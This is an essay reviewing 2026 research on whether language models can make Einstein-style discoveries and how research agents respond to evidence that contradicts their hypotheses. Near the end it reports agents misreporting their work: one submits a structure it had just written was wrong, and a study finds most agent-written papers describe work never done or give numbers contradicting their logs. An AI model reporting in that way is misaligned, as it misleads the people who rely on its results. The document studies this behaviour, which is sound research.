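Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test with old texts at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, recounts the proposal and a *Nature* report on the attempts that followed. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯,对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) gives a different version, in which the model has the science of 1901 and must produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity.

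The 1905 and 1911 versions involve different kinds of conflict. In 1905 Einstein faced an internal contradiction about the speed of light. In 1911 the main conflict was between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly over any distance, and special relativity, under which nothing can influence anything else faster than light. There was also a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Even a strict agent could have kept working on both theories then.

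Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models cannot make discoveries like general relativity. Einstein had too little data to infer the theory from observations, and he could not deduce its axioms, because axioms are where deduction starts. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction, the invention of a new explanatory hypothesis. On this view, a current model could plausibly prove theorems from Einstein's premises but is "structurally incapable" of finding the premises.

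The point about scarce data is good, but a single historical case can't establish the limits of a kind of program. In May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan regards this as real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions, although it still combined ideas from the mathematical literature. People had also chosen the problem and stated it precisely, which nobody had done for Einstein.

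### GPT-1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to the Hassabis test with a model called GPT-1900, part of a project named Machina Mirabilis. The model has 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* gives the stages of training for one version:

1. Train a base model on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900.
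2. Continue the training on physics texts.
3. Fine-tune the model on examples of physics questions and answers.
4. Apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the last stage, the model receives evidence such as the photoelectric effect, black-body radiation or radioactive decay, and has to work out why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain it. Another language model judges the answers. Hla calls these problems contradictions, but they are anomalies.

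In the photoelectric effect, light releases electrons from a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but does not make them faster, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. Einstein proposed that light of frequency f delivers its energy in separate amounts of hf, so an electron that needs energy W to escape leaves with at most hf − W. GPT-1900's best answer came close to the first part of this explanation. According to 张, it proposed that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses.

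The model's answer stopped there, without linking the energy of a pulse to the frequency of the light, so it cannot be used to predict the speed of the electrons. Hla also gave the model the thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity, in which someone in a closed lift cannot tell acceleration from gravity. In most cases the model failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without connecting the phenomena. The version in the model card scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation. The card does not explain the scale, so the score is mainly useful for comparison with other versions, of which Hla rates v11 the best.

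The answer about pulses is weak evidence of discovery, partly because later text may have leaked into the training data. Another of Hla's model cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard 22-billion-token base "includes some post-1900 data", and Hla trained a separate base model to exclude it. The version that scored 0.58 apparently started from the standard one. The answer may also have come from pre-1900 text. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays were a succession of independent pulses in the ether, so very similar words were already in print.

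Modern physics can also reach the model through the judge. A judge trained on modern text can reward an answer for resembling the accepted one, even if the model has given no good argument for it. After thousands of such rewards, the model could drift towards quantum language without having read any. Hindsight also shaped the questions. Hla picked observations that turned out to require new physics, which physicists in 1900 could not have done, and the problems presuppose that the old physics has failed. Gouy's razor experiments also disagreed with an accepted theory, but explaining them took a better treatment of edges, not a new theory of light.

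The model is tiny by current standards, which also makes its failures hard to interpret. It can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words for the problem and the answer together. Hla has also trained *GPT-1905*, with the same number of parameters, on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers from before 1905. That cut-off would suit a test on special relativity. However, Planck and Einstein read much of their physics in German journals, so the training data probably lacks some of the most relevant work. A larger and better-informed model might do much better, but nobody can tell how much better from GPT-1900.

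### Talkie

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model of the same kind. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, and its training data is 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including scientific journals and patents. They ask whether a model like this could arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation or the photocopying process patented in 1942. They also repeat Hassabis's question about general relativity, though tests on Talkie could not answer it, because the theory was already fifteen years old by 1930.

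The tests they report are less ambitious:

- **Later events.** They measured how improbable the model found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The events became more surprising after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the curve levelled off.
- **Programming.** They showed models trained on the old text a few Python programs and asked for new ones. The correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In one, a model turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.
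- **A modern twin.** They trained an identical model on recent web pages. Talkie did worse on standard tests, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

None of these tests gives the model evidence against a theory it has learned. The report is still useful for judging GPT-1900, because it documents how hard it is to keep modern information out of such a model. Despite a filter for anachronisms, Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also used a current Claude model to score Talkie's answers during training. An earlier version ended up "speaking in listicles", a habit it almost certainly learned from this scoring and not from historical texts such as etiquette manuals. If a modern model's scores alone can transmit a formatting style, they can presumably transmit some modern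 physics too.

The quality of old text is also a problem. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raises the figure to 70%. They expect to collect over a trillion tokens, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A model that capable would make failures on a Hassabis test more informative, but the leaks would still make successes doubtful.

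### Synthetic Universes

Changing the laws of physics avoids much of this trouble, because even a current model that has read everything ever published will not have seen the right answer. In September 2026 Chauhan described a set of such problems called Synthetic Universes. It pairs each "famous world", which follows a textbook law, with a "twisted twin", which follows a slightly different one. A version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gets a table of observations and tools for analysing them. The variables have neutral names, and the problem never mentions gravity or springs.

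Chauhan scores each answer twice. To pass on prediction, the agent's law has to forecast the rest of the observed motion and also a new motion with a different starting point. To pass on mechanism, the law has to have the right mathematical form. These are the results for the twenty altered worlds graded so far:

| World | Familiar law | Altered law | Passed on prediction | Passed on mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
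| Spring | Force ∝ x | Force ∝ x^1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | Force ∝ 1/r² | Force ∝ 1/r^2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | Force ∝ v | Force ∝ v^1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum | Acceleration ∝ sin θ | Extra factor of 1 + 0.4\|θ\| | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Two other families | Various | Under revision | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All | | | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

In the drag trial mentioned earlier, the agent let the exponent vary and got about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but then reported the simpler linear law. Doubling the speed doubles linear drag but roughly triples drag with an exponent of 1.6. The linear law still predicted the motion well enough to pass, because the body slows down under either law and the two forecasts end up close together.

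A preference for simple laws is not a mistake in general. Chauhan expresses the trade-off with Bayes's rule. If D is the data, T the altered law and F the familiar one, then

log [P(T given D) / P(F given D)] = log [P(D given T) / P(D given F)] + log [P(T) / P(F)]

If the familiar law starts out a thousand times as probable as the altered one, the data must be more than a thousand times as probable under the altered law to overturn the familiar one. Nobody can read those starting odds from a language model, so the formula is an ideal to compare its behaviour with. In this case the agent favoured the familiar law too strongly from the start. Real drag is roughly proportional to v for slow, small bodies and to v² for fast, large ones, so an exponent between 1 and 2 is not unusual.

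The agent did much better with gravity, finding an exponent near 2.3 in four of the five trials. In one of these, it rejected the inverse-square law because the orbit precessed, meaning its point of closest approach shifted from one orbit to the next. Under an exact inverse-square law, a single planet retraces the same ellipse. With an exponent of 2.3, a nearly circular orbit turns by about 70 degrees on each circuit. Asaph Hall had used the same reasoning on Mercury, whose orbit turns far more slowly. Three of the four successful trials still failed on prediction, probably because small errors in the other numbers built up over many orbits.

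The contrast suggests that agents give up a familiar law more readily when the data show something it rules out than when another law fits better. The failures with springs are compatible with this. An altered spring's period depends on the size of the oscillation, but data on oscillations of one size would not show that. Chauhan plans to vary the range of oscillation sizes to test how much evidence an agent needs.

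These results cannot yet show that familiarity caused the failures. Chauhan planned sixty trials, half of them controls in famous worlds, but had graded only two of the controls, both successes. The agent might also fail often with ordinary springs. Chauhan also had not finished checking whether the data were good enough to distinguish the laws. One of the families under revision had an unintended conserved quantity, which the agent kept finding.

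### NewtonBench and newer models

NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, is a larger set of altered laws, with 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. In one task, gravity falls off as r^1.5, so doubling the distance divides the force by about 2.8 instead of 4. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), each area has three versions of the law at each of three levels of difficulty, and each version appears alone, in a simple system of other equations, and in a complex one. The agent chooses its own experiments, and the main score depends on whether its formula is equivalent to the hidden one, ignoring the values of the constants. *Model Discovery Agent* notes that the changes keep the units consistent, so a model can't spot the wrong formulas just by checking units.

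This tests mechanism more strictly than Synthetic Universes does, since a good forecast from the wrong law does not count. But the agent knows from the start which variables matter, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, while Einstein had no such help in 1905.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on altered versions of formulas from recent research. For example, they took a published law for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake and added a term for energy that the rock absorbs. A model scored 50 out of 100 for returning the published formula and 100 for finding the complete altered formula. GPT-6 averaged 72, compared with 58 to 59 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the fourteen models averaged around 50 or less. Models are therefore quickly getting better at finding unfamiliar structure,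 though the published formulas in this test were still partly correct.

Huang and colleagues also examined the formulas that models considered before submitting one. Weaker models came up with laws as good as those of the leading models, but submitted worse ones. The drag trial fits this pattern, since the agent had a nearly correct law and chose another.

A program can also predict well without any single law to submit. According to 张, Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different wrong law for each system. These laws conflict if each applies everywhere, but nobody would find the conflict by checking forecasts for one system at a time.

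### Parallel worlds described in plain language

The problems so far give the agent numbers and ask for a formula. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, instead describes what an observer would see in each of three worlds, in everyday words:

- In the first, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv). A block moves at full pace as soon as someone pulls it and stops when the pull ends.
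- The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and fire rises because that is its nature.
- In the third, called Decay World, pendulum swings, temperatures, spinning tops and orbits all shrink by 1% per second, with no friction or other cause.

The model has to find rules that explain the observations, restate them precisely, use them to make predictions and then review its own work. It is not allowed to use words such as "inertia" or "energy". Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times in each world. Together, they passed 6 of 15 trials in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in the Aristotle world and none in Decay World. More recent models would probably do better.

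The models often slipped back into ordinary physics. In the F = mv world, Gemini restored F = ma in four of its five trials. The failure in Decay World was subtler, because the models stated the new rule but calculated with an old one. Of 60 numerical predictions, none went in the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size, most often because the model applied the decay to energy. If a spring's amplitude starts at 10 cm and falls by 1% per second, it is 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. If the energy falls by 1% per second instead, the amplitude is still about 6 cm, because energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude.

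In its self-review, the model usually missed such errors, reporting none in 67% to 83% of the trials that contained one, depending on the world.

The Aristotelian world comes closest to testing whether a model can use a theory without believing it. A model's training data contain Aristotle's mechanics mostly as an example of what physicists got wrong, yet GPT-5.5 succeeded in working within it in four of five trials. Zhang's scoring may understate this ability. In one trial, Claude wrote that it would not "silently import" the standard answer that a feather falls just like an iron ball. Zhang counted the remark as a leak, because the rules forbid naming a modern idea even to set it aside. But a research agent would benefit from keeping track of which answer belongs to which theory, as Claude did here.

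Zhang also lets a model leave one conflict unresolved. In Aristotle's physics, forced motion should stop when the mover is gone, but an arrow keeps flying after it leaves the bowstring. A model can pass by explaining the flight with a push that gradually fades, or by flagging the problem as unresolved. This is a small tolerance for an anomaly, and the only place in these tests where a model gets credit for leaving a conflict open.

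### Why none of this tests tolerance

In most of these tests, agents had more trouble sticking to an unfamiliar law than thinking of one. An agent might fit the right exponent but report a different one, or state a new rule but calculate with an old one. Physicists using Bohr's model of the atom in 1913 also had to stick to the new rules and keep the classical radiation law out of their calculations.

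But the altered laws in Synthetic Universes and NewtonBench are designed to be consistent. The agent has to replace one consistent theory with another, and an agent that rejects every inconsistent theory could do that as well as any other. The problems given to GPT-1900 do come from a period when physicists used conflicting assumptions, but the judge rewards answers that resemble the later physics, not useful calculations with a theory that has an unsolved problem.

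Decay World contains a contradiction by accident. Zhang summarizes its rule as every directly measurable quantity losing 1% of its value per second. A top's rate of rotation and the time it takes to turn once are both measurable. When the rate falls by 1%, the time rises, so the rule implies that the time both falls and rises. The rule works only if it is restricted to certain quantities, a kind of choice that chunk and permeate makes explicit. The models received only the observations, not the rule, and Zhang did not score how they would handle the contradiction. Some of the wrong ratios may come from uncertainty about which quantities the rule covers, as well as from reliance on familiar physics.

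A real test would give an agent premises that contradict each other but predict well under some conditions, with no consistent replacement within reach. Kirchhoff's diffraction theory has such premises, but current models have been trained on accounts of what physicists later learned about it, so the test would need new ones. The agent would earn points for correct predictions where the theory works and for declining to predict where it doesn't. An agent that rejected every inconsistent theory would score nothing on the first part, and one that ignored the contradiction would do badly on the second.

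## What research agents do when evidence contradicts their hypothesis

The altered-law tests measured whether an agent can give up physics it learned from textbooks. In everyday research, an agent more often has to give up a guess it made recently because an experiment contradicts it. Such conflicts are anomalies, so the strict rule doesn't cover them. But an agent that handles anomalies badly would probably handle internal contradictions badly too, since both require it to notice the conflict and work out which assumption caused it.

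An agent can leave a conflict unresolved because it never noticed it, perhaps having never taken the measurement or worked out what its hypothesis predicted. It can also notice the conflict and ignore it. A third option is to shelve the conflict, as Bohr did with electrodynamics. He knew which law he was suspending, suspended it only for electrons in stationary states, and kept using the classical theory for large orbits. All three responses look the same from the outside, because the work continues and the hypothesis survives, but Bohr's success is an argument only for shelving.

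### More than 25,000 runs in eight domains

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of research agents on tasks from eight domains. In four domains, the agent mostly carries out a known procedure, such as simulating molten silica or operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, it has to form and test hypotheses to identify the metal ions in a solution, infer a molecule's structure from its spectra, or work out how a hidden network of resistors is wired. The eighth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, falls in between.

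The agents combined two simple scaffolds with three language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. These models are well behind those of late 2026. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, while researchers were testing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra by autumn 2026.

To study how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues took a sample of the written records of runs, called traces, and had Sonnet 4.5 label them in two passes:

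1. It marked the messages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements about evidence, commitments or final answers.
2. It drew arrows between related items, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, or from a piece of evidence to a hypothesis that it contradicted.

They then searched the resulting diagrams for fixed patterns. If no arrow leads from a result to any judgement or hypothesis, the trace contains ignored evidence. If evidence led the agent to replace one hypothesis with another, the trace contains a revision after refutation. These are the percentages of traces with each pattern:

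| Pattern | All | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Beliefs never updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Contradiction left unrepaired | – | 23% | 24% | 8% |

In the first row, a trace counts if it contains the pattern even once, so a single unused result in thirty tool calls is enough. That probably explains why the rate is highest (82%) in the procedural domains, where much of the output is routine, and lowest (60%) where the agent has hypotheses to test. It may also explain why Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, ignored evidence in the most traces, since it tended to make more tool calls than the other two.

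The second and third rows have a different problem, which is that an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise. The last row matters most for the question of tolerance. In nearly a quarter of their traces, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o met a contradiction but did not revise the hypothesis or consider an alternative.

The labels are somewhat uncertain. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with Sonnet 4.5's labels 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. But they seem to have checked only existing labels and arrows. Ignored evidence shows up as a missing arrow, so they may not have caught arrows that were wrongly left out. Sonnet 4.5 was told to leave an arrow out when in doubt, which would make the agents look worse than they were. It was also labelling some of its own work. A summary in the appendix gives the rate of revision after refutation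 as only 4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, which doesn't fit the detailed table or the overall figure of 26%.

Ríos-García and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not depend on the labels, in which they started new runs from the recorded steps of old ones. In the ion and spectroscopy tasks, agents that took over a failed run shortly before its end succeeded at most 12% of the time, so they rarely recovered from wrong reasoning already in their history. Starting from the early steps of a successful run did not help much. The choice of scaffold hardly affected success, which suggests that better prompts may not fix these habits, though the study tested only two simple scaffolds.

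### A contradiction that the agent wrote down

In one trace, Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a compound from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated the ester's spectrum. An isopropyl group contains two identical methyl groups with three hydrogens each, so the simulation had a signal from six hydrogens at 1.46 parts per million. The measured signal, at 1.43, came from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations are approximations and can have errors.

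Simulation error doesn't explain a mismatch in the hydrogen count. A simulation can put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the structure determines that count, and an isopropyl group always has six methyl hydrogens.

Bohr also kept a hypothesis despite a conflict he had seen. But his hypothesis conflicted with a law he did not need for calculating the spectrum, and it got the spectrum right. The agent's hypothesis conflicted with the measurements it was supposed to explain. When Bohr faced that kind of conflict, over the helium lines, he corrected his calculation instead of setting the problem aside.

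Bohr also excused much less than the agent did. His exception was narrow, whereas "simulations can have errors" would excuse any mismatch between any structure and any spectrum. An agent that accepts that excuse can no longer find out that it is wrong. Popper's complaint about people who answer every criticism with "why not?" applies to this agent much better than to Bohr.

### Why decisive evidence goes unused

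In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) could trace such failures to their source because they had built the systems that the agents studied. Each system is a simulated organism with 20 invented genes, three external signals and three visible traits. It has one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent can raise, lower or block genes, switch on signals, and see what happens to the traits. It must name the fault, then propose a change that makes the organism healthy again.

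Agents cured organisms much more often than they found the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but found the fault in only 55% of them, and Sonnet 4.6 cured all 20 but found the fault in 35%. An agent can cure an organism without finding the fault because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for it.

In 43 of the 60 organisms, at least one wrong diagnosis fitted the initial symptoms but an available experiment could rule it out. The agents ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, but named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions where they ran one. They typically ran 16 more experiments after first obtaining this evidence, so it hadn't come too late. In one session, an agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result matched the true fault and was inconsistent with a fault in G008. The agent still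 blamed G008 14 experiments later, although the agent's cure worked.

Gogleva and colleagues then gave seven models the records of earlier sessions, with varying amounts of help. When the models also received a list of the results to expect from every experiment under each of two competing faults, they chose correctly in 88% to 100% of cases, even though the decisive result was deep in a long log. They chose correctly in only 51% to 74% of cases when they had to work out the expected results themselves.

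The models were mostly willing to revise their hypotheses, but they often failed to recognize contradictory evidence. To see that a result contradicts a hypothesis, an agent must first work out what the hypothesis predicts. Many conflicts in these sessions went unnoticed because the models hadn't done this. These cases look like stubbornness in the record, but a rule about how to respond to contradictions would not have helped.

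Agents that both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty component were right 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that changed it in only one direction. Some of that gap must come from agents testing a gene more thoroughly once they suspected it.

The models also made the opposite mistake of dropping a hypothesis without good reason. When two faults would produce nearly the same result, so the experiment could not distinguish them, models often picked the numerically closer one instead of answering that the result was uninformative. They made this mistake in 5 to 13 of 43 cases, depending on the model.

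Newer models weigh evidence very well when a problem states the competing hypotheses explicitly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a fixed list of invented protein classes with a starting probability for each. After each experiment, they compared the models' updated probabilities with the exact answer from Bayes's rule. Models that answered without reasoning first generally broke the rule. Recent reasoning models matched the exact answer, and when they could also run code, they came close to it even in problems that have no exact formula. This makes it unlikely that the habits in the older traces come from an inability to weigh evidence, although real research doesn't come with a list of hypotheses and what each one implies.

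Agents also seldom compare their hypotheses with the evidence explicitly on their own. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work never wrote down a belief and updated it against the evidence. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), experts found the agents' first hypotheses interesting, but the agents struggled to come up with anything new after the results falsified them.

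### Answers that should change with the data

If an agent gives the right answer, it is hard to tell whether the answer came from the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, found a way to check. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in many individual cells, and made three altered versions of each data file:

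- **Evidence kept.** They shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the labels, which leaves the right answer unchanged.
- **Evidence withdrawn.** They removed whatever supported the right answer, for example by deleting a gene.
- **Evidence reversed.** They changed the data so that they supported a different option.

They then defined evidence-grounded accuracy as the share of runs in which an agent answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or reports that the data are inconclusive when the evidence is removed, and switches to the newly supported option when the evidence is reversed.

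Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%.

One question asks which gene researchers used as a marker for endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. In the original file PECAM1 stands out most clearly in endothelial cells, and it is the correct answer. The second file lacks PECAM1. In the third, PECAM1 and PAX7 have swapped values in every cell, so the data now point to PAX7. Zhang and Li had 16 runs on this question, including some with GPT-5.6 models:

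| Runs | Original file | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, reporting that the data cannot decide | PAX7 |
| 2 (GPT-5.6-Terra) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, no such report | PAX7 |
| 11 (all others) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, no such report | PECAM1 |

All 16 runs were right on the original file, so ordinary accuracy is 100%. Only the three Haiku runs met every condition, so evidence-grounded accuracy is 3/16, or 19%. After the deletion, Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was missing from the gene list and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The benchmark's own scoring gave full marks to the eleven runs that still chose PECAM1 after the swap and none to the five whose answers matched the changed data.

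The same question shows a weakness in the measure. Read literally, the question is which marker the researchers used, and they used PECAM1 regardless of later changes to the file. An agent that stuck with PECAM1 was right about both the study and blood vessels.

Zhang and Li got clearer evidence by replacing every gene name in ten of the questions with a meaningless code, both in the data and in the text. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about chance, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. So the agents could read the data well, but familiar gene names had made them less likely to follow it.

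The multiple-choice format caused some of the trouble with deleted evidence. When Zhang and Li added an option saying the data were insufficient, the Claude models chose it in 57% of the runs with deleted evidence and in none of the runs with the original data. The added option made much less difference when the evidence was reversed and the right response was to give a different answer.

### A peak that the agents did not look for

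In both of these experiments, the contrary evidence was easy to get. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) tested whether agents would go and find it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to discover an equation for a quantity y that depends on two of three inputs. As one of those two, x₂, increases from 0 to 10, y falls smoothly except for a narrow peak that covers 7% of the range. The peak rises above the smooth curve by up to 31 times the measurement noise. The starting data contained no measurements inside the peak.

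In each of 12 rounds the agent proposed up to three equations and chose two new points to measure. If it had picked the 24 values of x₂ at random, the chance of at least one landing in the peak region would have been

1 − (1 − 0.07)²⁴ ≈ 0.82

Sonnet 5.5 measured inside the region in 19 of 32 trials (59%), and GPT-6.1-Sol did so in one (3%). A simple procedure that always measured the middle of the widest gap measured inside it in all 32.

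Cang traces the failure to two sensible habits. The first is a preference for simple equations. The agents saw their equations ranked by a score that adds a penalty of ln N for each adjustable number, where N is the number of measurements. A peak needs a height, a position and a width, so with 20 measurements it adds about 9 points to the penalty, and it doesn't improve the fit if there are no data inside the peak. The second habit is to measure where the leading equations disagree. These were all smooth curves, which agreed across the gap and differed mainly near x₂ = 0. GPT-6.1-Sol followed the disagreement more closely than Sonnet 5.5 did, and took 70% of its measurements at x₂ = 0 or x₂ = 2.

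A more trivial habit, choosing whole numbers, also affected the results. Both agents did this for x₂ about four-fifths of the time, and Sonnet 5.5 reached 19 of the 23 peak regions that contained a whole number but none of the nine that did not.

In 31 of its 32 trials, then, GPT-6.1-Sol had no conflict to respond to, so instructing it to reject a contradicted equation at once or to keep working with it would have made no difference. The final equations were consistent and fitted every measurement taken, but they were wrong by several times the noise.

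When Sonnet 5.5 did measure the peak, it usually responded well. In a larger set of 64 trials, it got a strong signal from the peak in 19, and in 16 of those an equation with a peak rose to the top of the ranking. It recovered the full law in all ten trials in which it measured three or more positions inside the region, in one of the five with two positions, and in none of the 17 with one. An agent that has recognised a peak will naturally measure it again, so extra measurements alone may not have been enough to recover the law in the other trials. Weak signals were easier to overlook, and Sonnet 5.5 solved two of the 13 trials in which the first signs of the peak were faint.

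The agents in this study couldn't run code or use a calculator, and a good program could have revealed the gap. Still, they are much newer than Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and they failed at an earlier stage. Physicists in 1913 didn't have this problem with Bohr's atom, because its conflict with electrodynamics was obvious from the start.

### When an agent should distrust the data

It can be reasonable to keep a hypothesis that the evidence contradicts. In 1906 the physicist Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that disagreed with special relativity. Einstein acknowledged the disagreement in a review article the following year. He could not point to an error in the measurements, but he kept the theory and wrote that only more varied observations could settle the matter. Later experiments supported special relativity.

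Single data sets are often unreliable in biology too. Zhang and Li began with 22 questions that the supplied data should have answered, but had to drop four because the original, unaltered data did not support the official answer. In one, the gene that the benchmark treated as a marker for a type of brain cell marked those cells less strongly than another of the options. In such cases, an agent that relied only on the data would have contradicted the published conclusion, and it is not obvious which was wrong.

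The best example of an agent being right to discount contradictory evidence is a question about rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein of the eye's rod cells. Zhang and Li had altered the data file so that rhodopsin's gene, RHO, seemed to be active in cone cells. Sonnet 5 noticed this, correctly concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated", and answered rods. Suppose that one data file in a thousand has a mislabelled column, and that the chance of the textbooks being wrong about rhodopsin is one in a million. Either would explain the result, so a bad column is about a thousand times as likely. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* makes the general point that a surprising observation can count against a whole theory, one local mechanism, the experimental method or the source of the data.

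Zhang and Li reply that the agents selectively doubted the evidence that contradicted the expected answer. Up to a point, anyone with strong prior knowledge should do the same. Other behavior they found is harder to excuse. The agents followed biologically unremarkable reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only 67% of the time, compared with 61% for all reversals. Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, so they either ignored it or missed it. Sonnet 5's answer about rhodopsin, by contrast, comes close to shelving, since it stated the conflict and gave a reason that someone could check.

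Agents also sometimes revise their beliefs too much. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose successive batches of experiments, for instance to find the best conditions for a chemical reaction. A rational agent cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind, because if it could, it would have changed its mind already. All five models failed a test based on this principle by overreacting to new data, most of all after the first batch. The measurement is indirect, because another language model estimated the agents' beliefs from their written reasoning. Still, the result counts against the simple picture, which Bisht and colleagues share, of systems that discard discrepant measurements as noise. Perhaps models hold on to textbook facts, like the marker for endothelial cells, but give up vaguer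 expectations too easily.

Trusting prior knowledge over a data set is defensible as long as the agent reports the disagreement. Sonnet 5 wrote that it had chosen rods "from known biology, not from the RHO data", so a reader would know to check the column. Agents are often much less candid in their finished papers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done, did not match the agent's code, or contained numbers that contradicted the agent's records. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents failed on every paper. GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, which may explain part of its lead. A single violation was enough to fail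 a paper, but every agent had received the rules in advance, including that each number in the paper must match an entry in the logs.

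## Would a strict agent have done worse science?

An agent that writes down a contradiction and then submits the contradicted answer makes the strict rule look attractive. The argument against the rule draws on history and has four premises:

1. Scientists have done productive work with assumptions that contradict one another.
2. A strict agent would have abandoned that work.
3. No consistent substitute was available at a similar cost.
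4. Automated research is similar enough to human research for the lesson to carry over.

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the famous theories were really inconsistent. It is harder to settle what a strict agent would have lost, because we can't observe how science would have gone if it had rejected those theories.

### Belief, use and the faulty part

Kevin Davey argued in 2014 that nobody has found a good case of scientists being justified in believing an inconsistent theory. Martínez-Ordaz (2017), in *Holism, Inconsistency Toleration and Inconsistencies between Theory and Observation*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

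- Scientists use theories to explain things, and a good explanation needs claims that they are justified in believing.
- The statements of a contradictory theory cannot all be true, so nobody is justified in believing all of them.
- Scientists who find a contradiction therefore stop trusting the part that causes it and keep the well-confirmed remainder, which is consistent.

One of Davey's examples is the unexplained rotation of Mercury's orbit, which led astronomers to look for an unseen planet or a cloud of dust. On Davey's reading, they still trusted the law of gravity but no longer trusted their inventory of matter near the Sun.

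Davey is probably right about belief, but his argument gives no reason to stop calculating with inconsistent theories, and the historical argument depends only on scientists having used them. Martínez-Ordaz points out that scientists often predict with statements they know to be false, such as that the Sun and the Earth are an isolated pair. The physicist Oliver Heaviside, whom Vickers quotes, asked in 1899 whether he should refuse his dinner because he did not fully understand digestion, and advised people to "let the logic be left for later work". Brown (2017), in *Paraconsistency, Pluralistic Models and Reasoning in Climate Science*, adds that even if nobody believed the premises, someone still has to explain how people reasoned from them without deriving nonsense.

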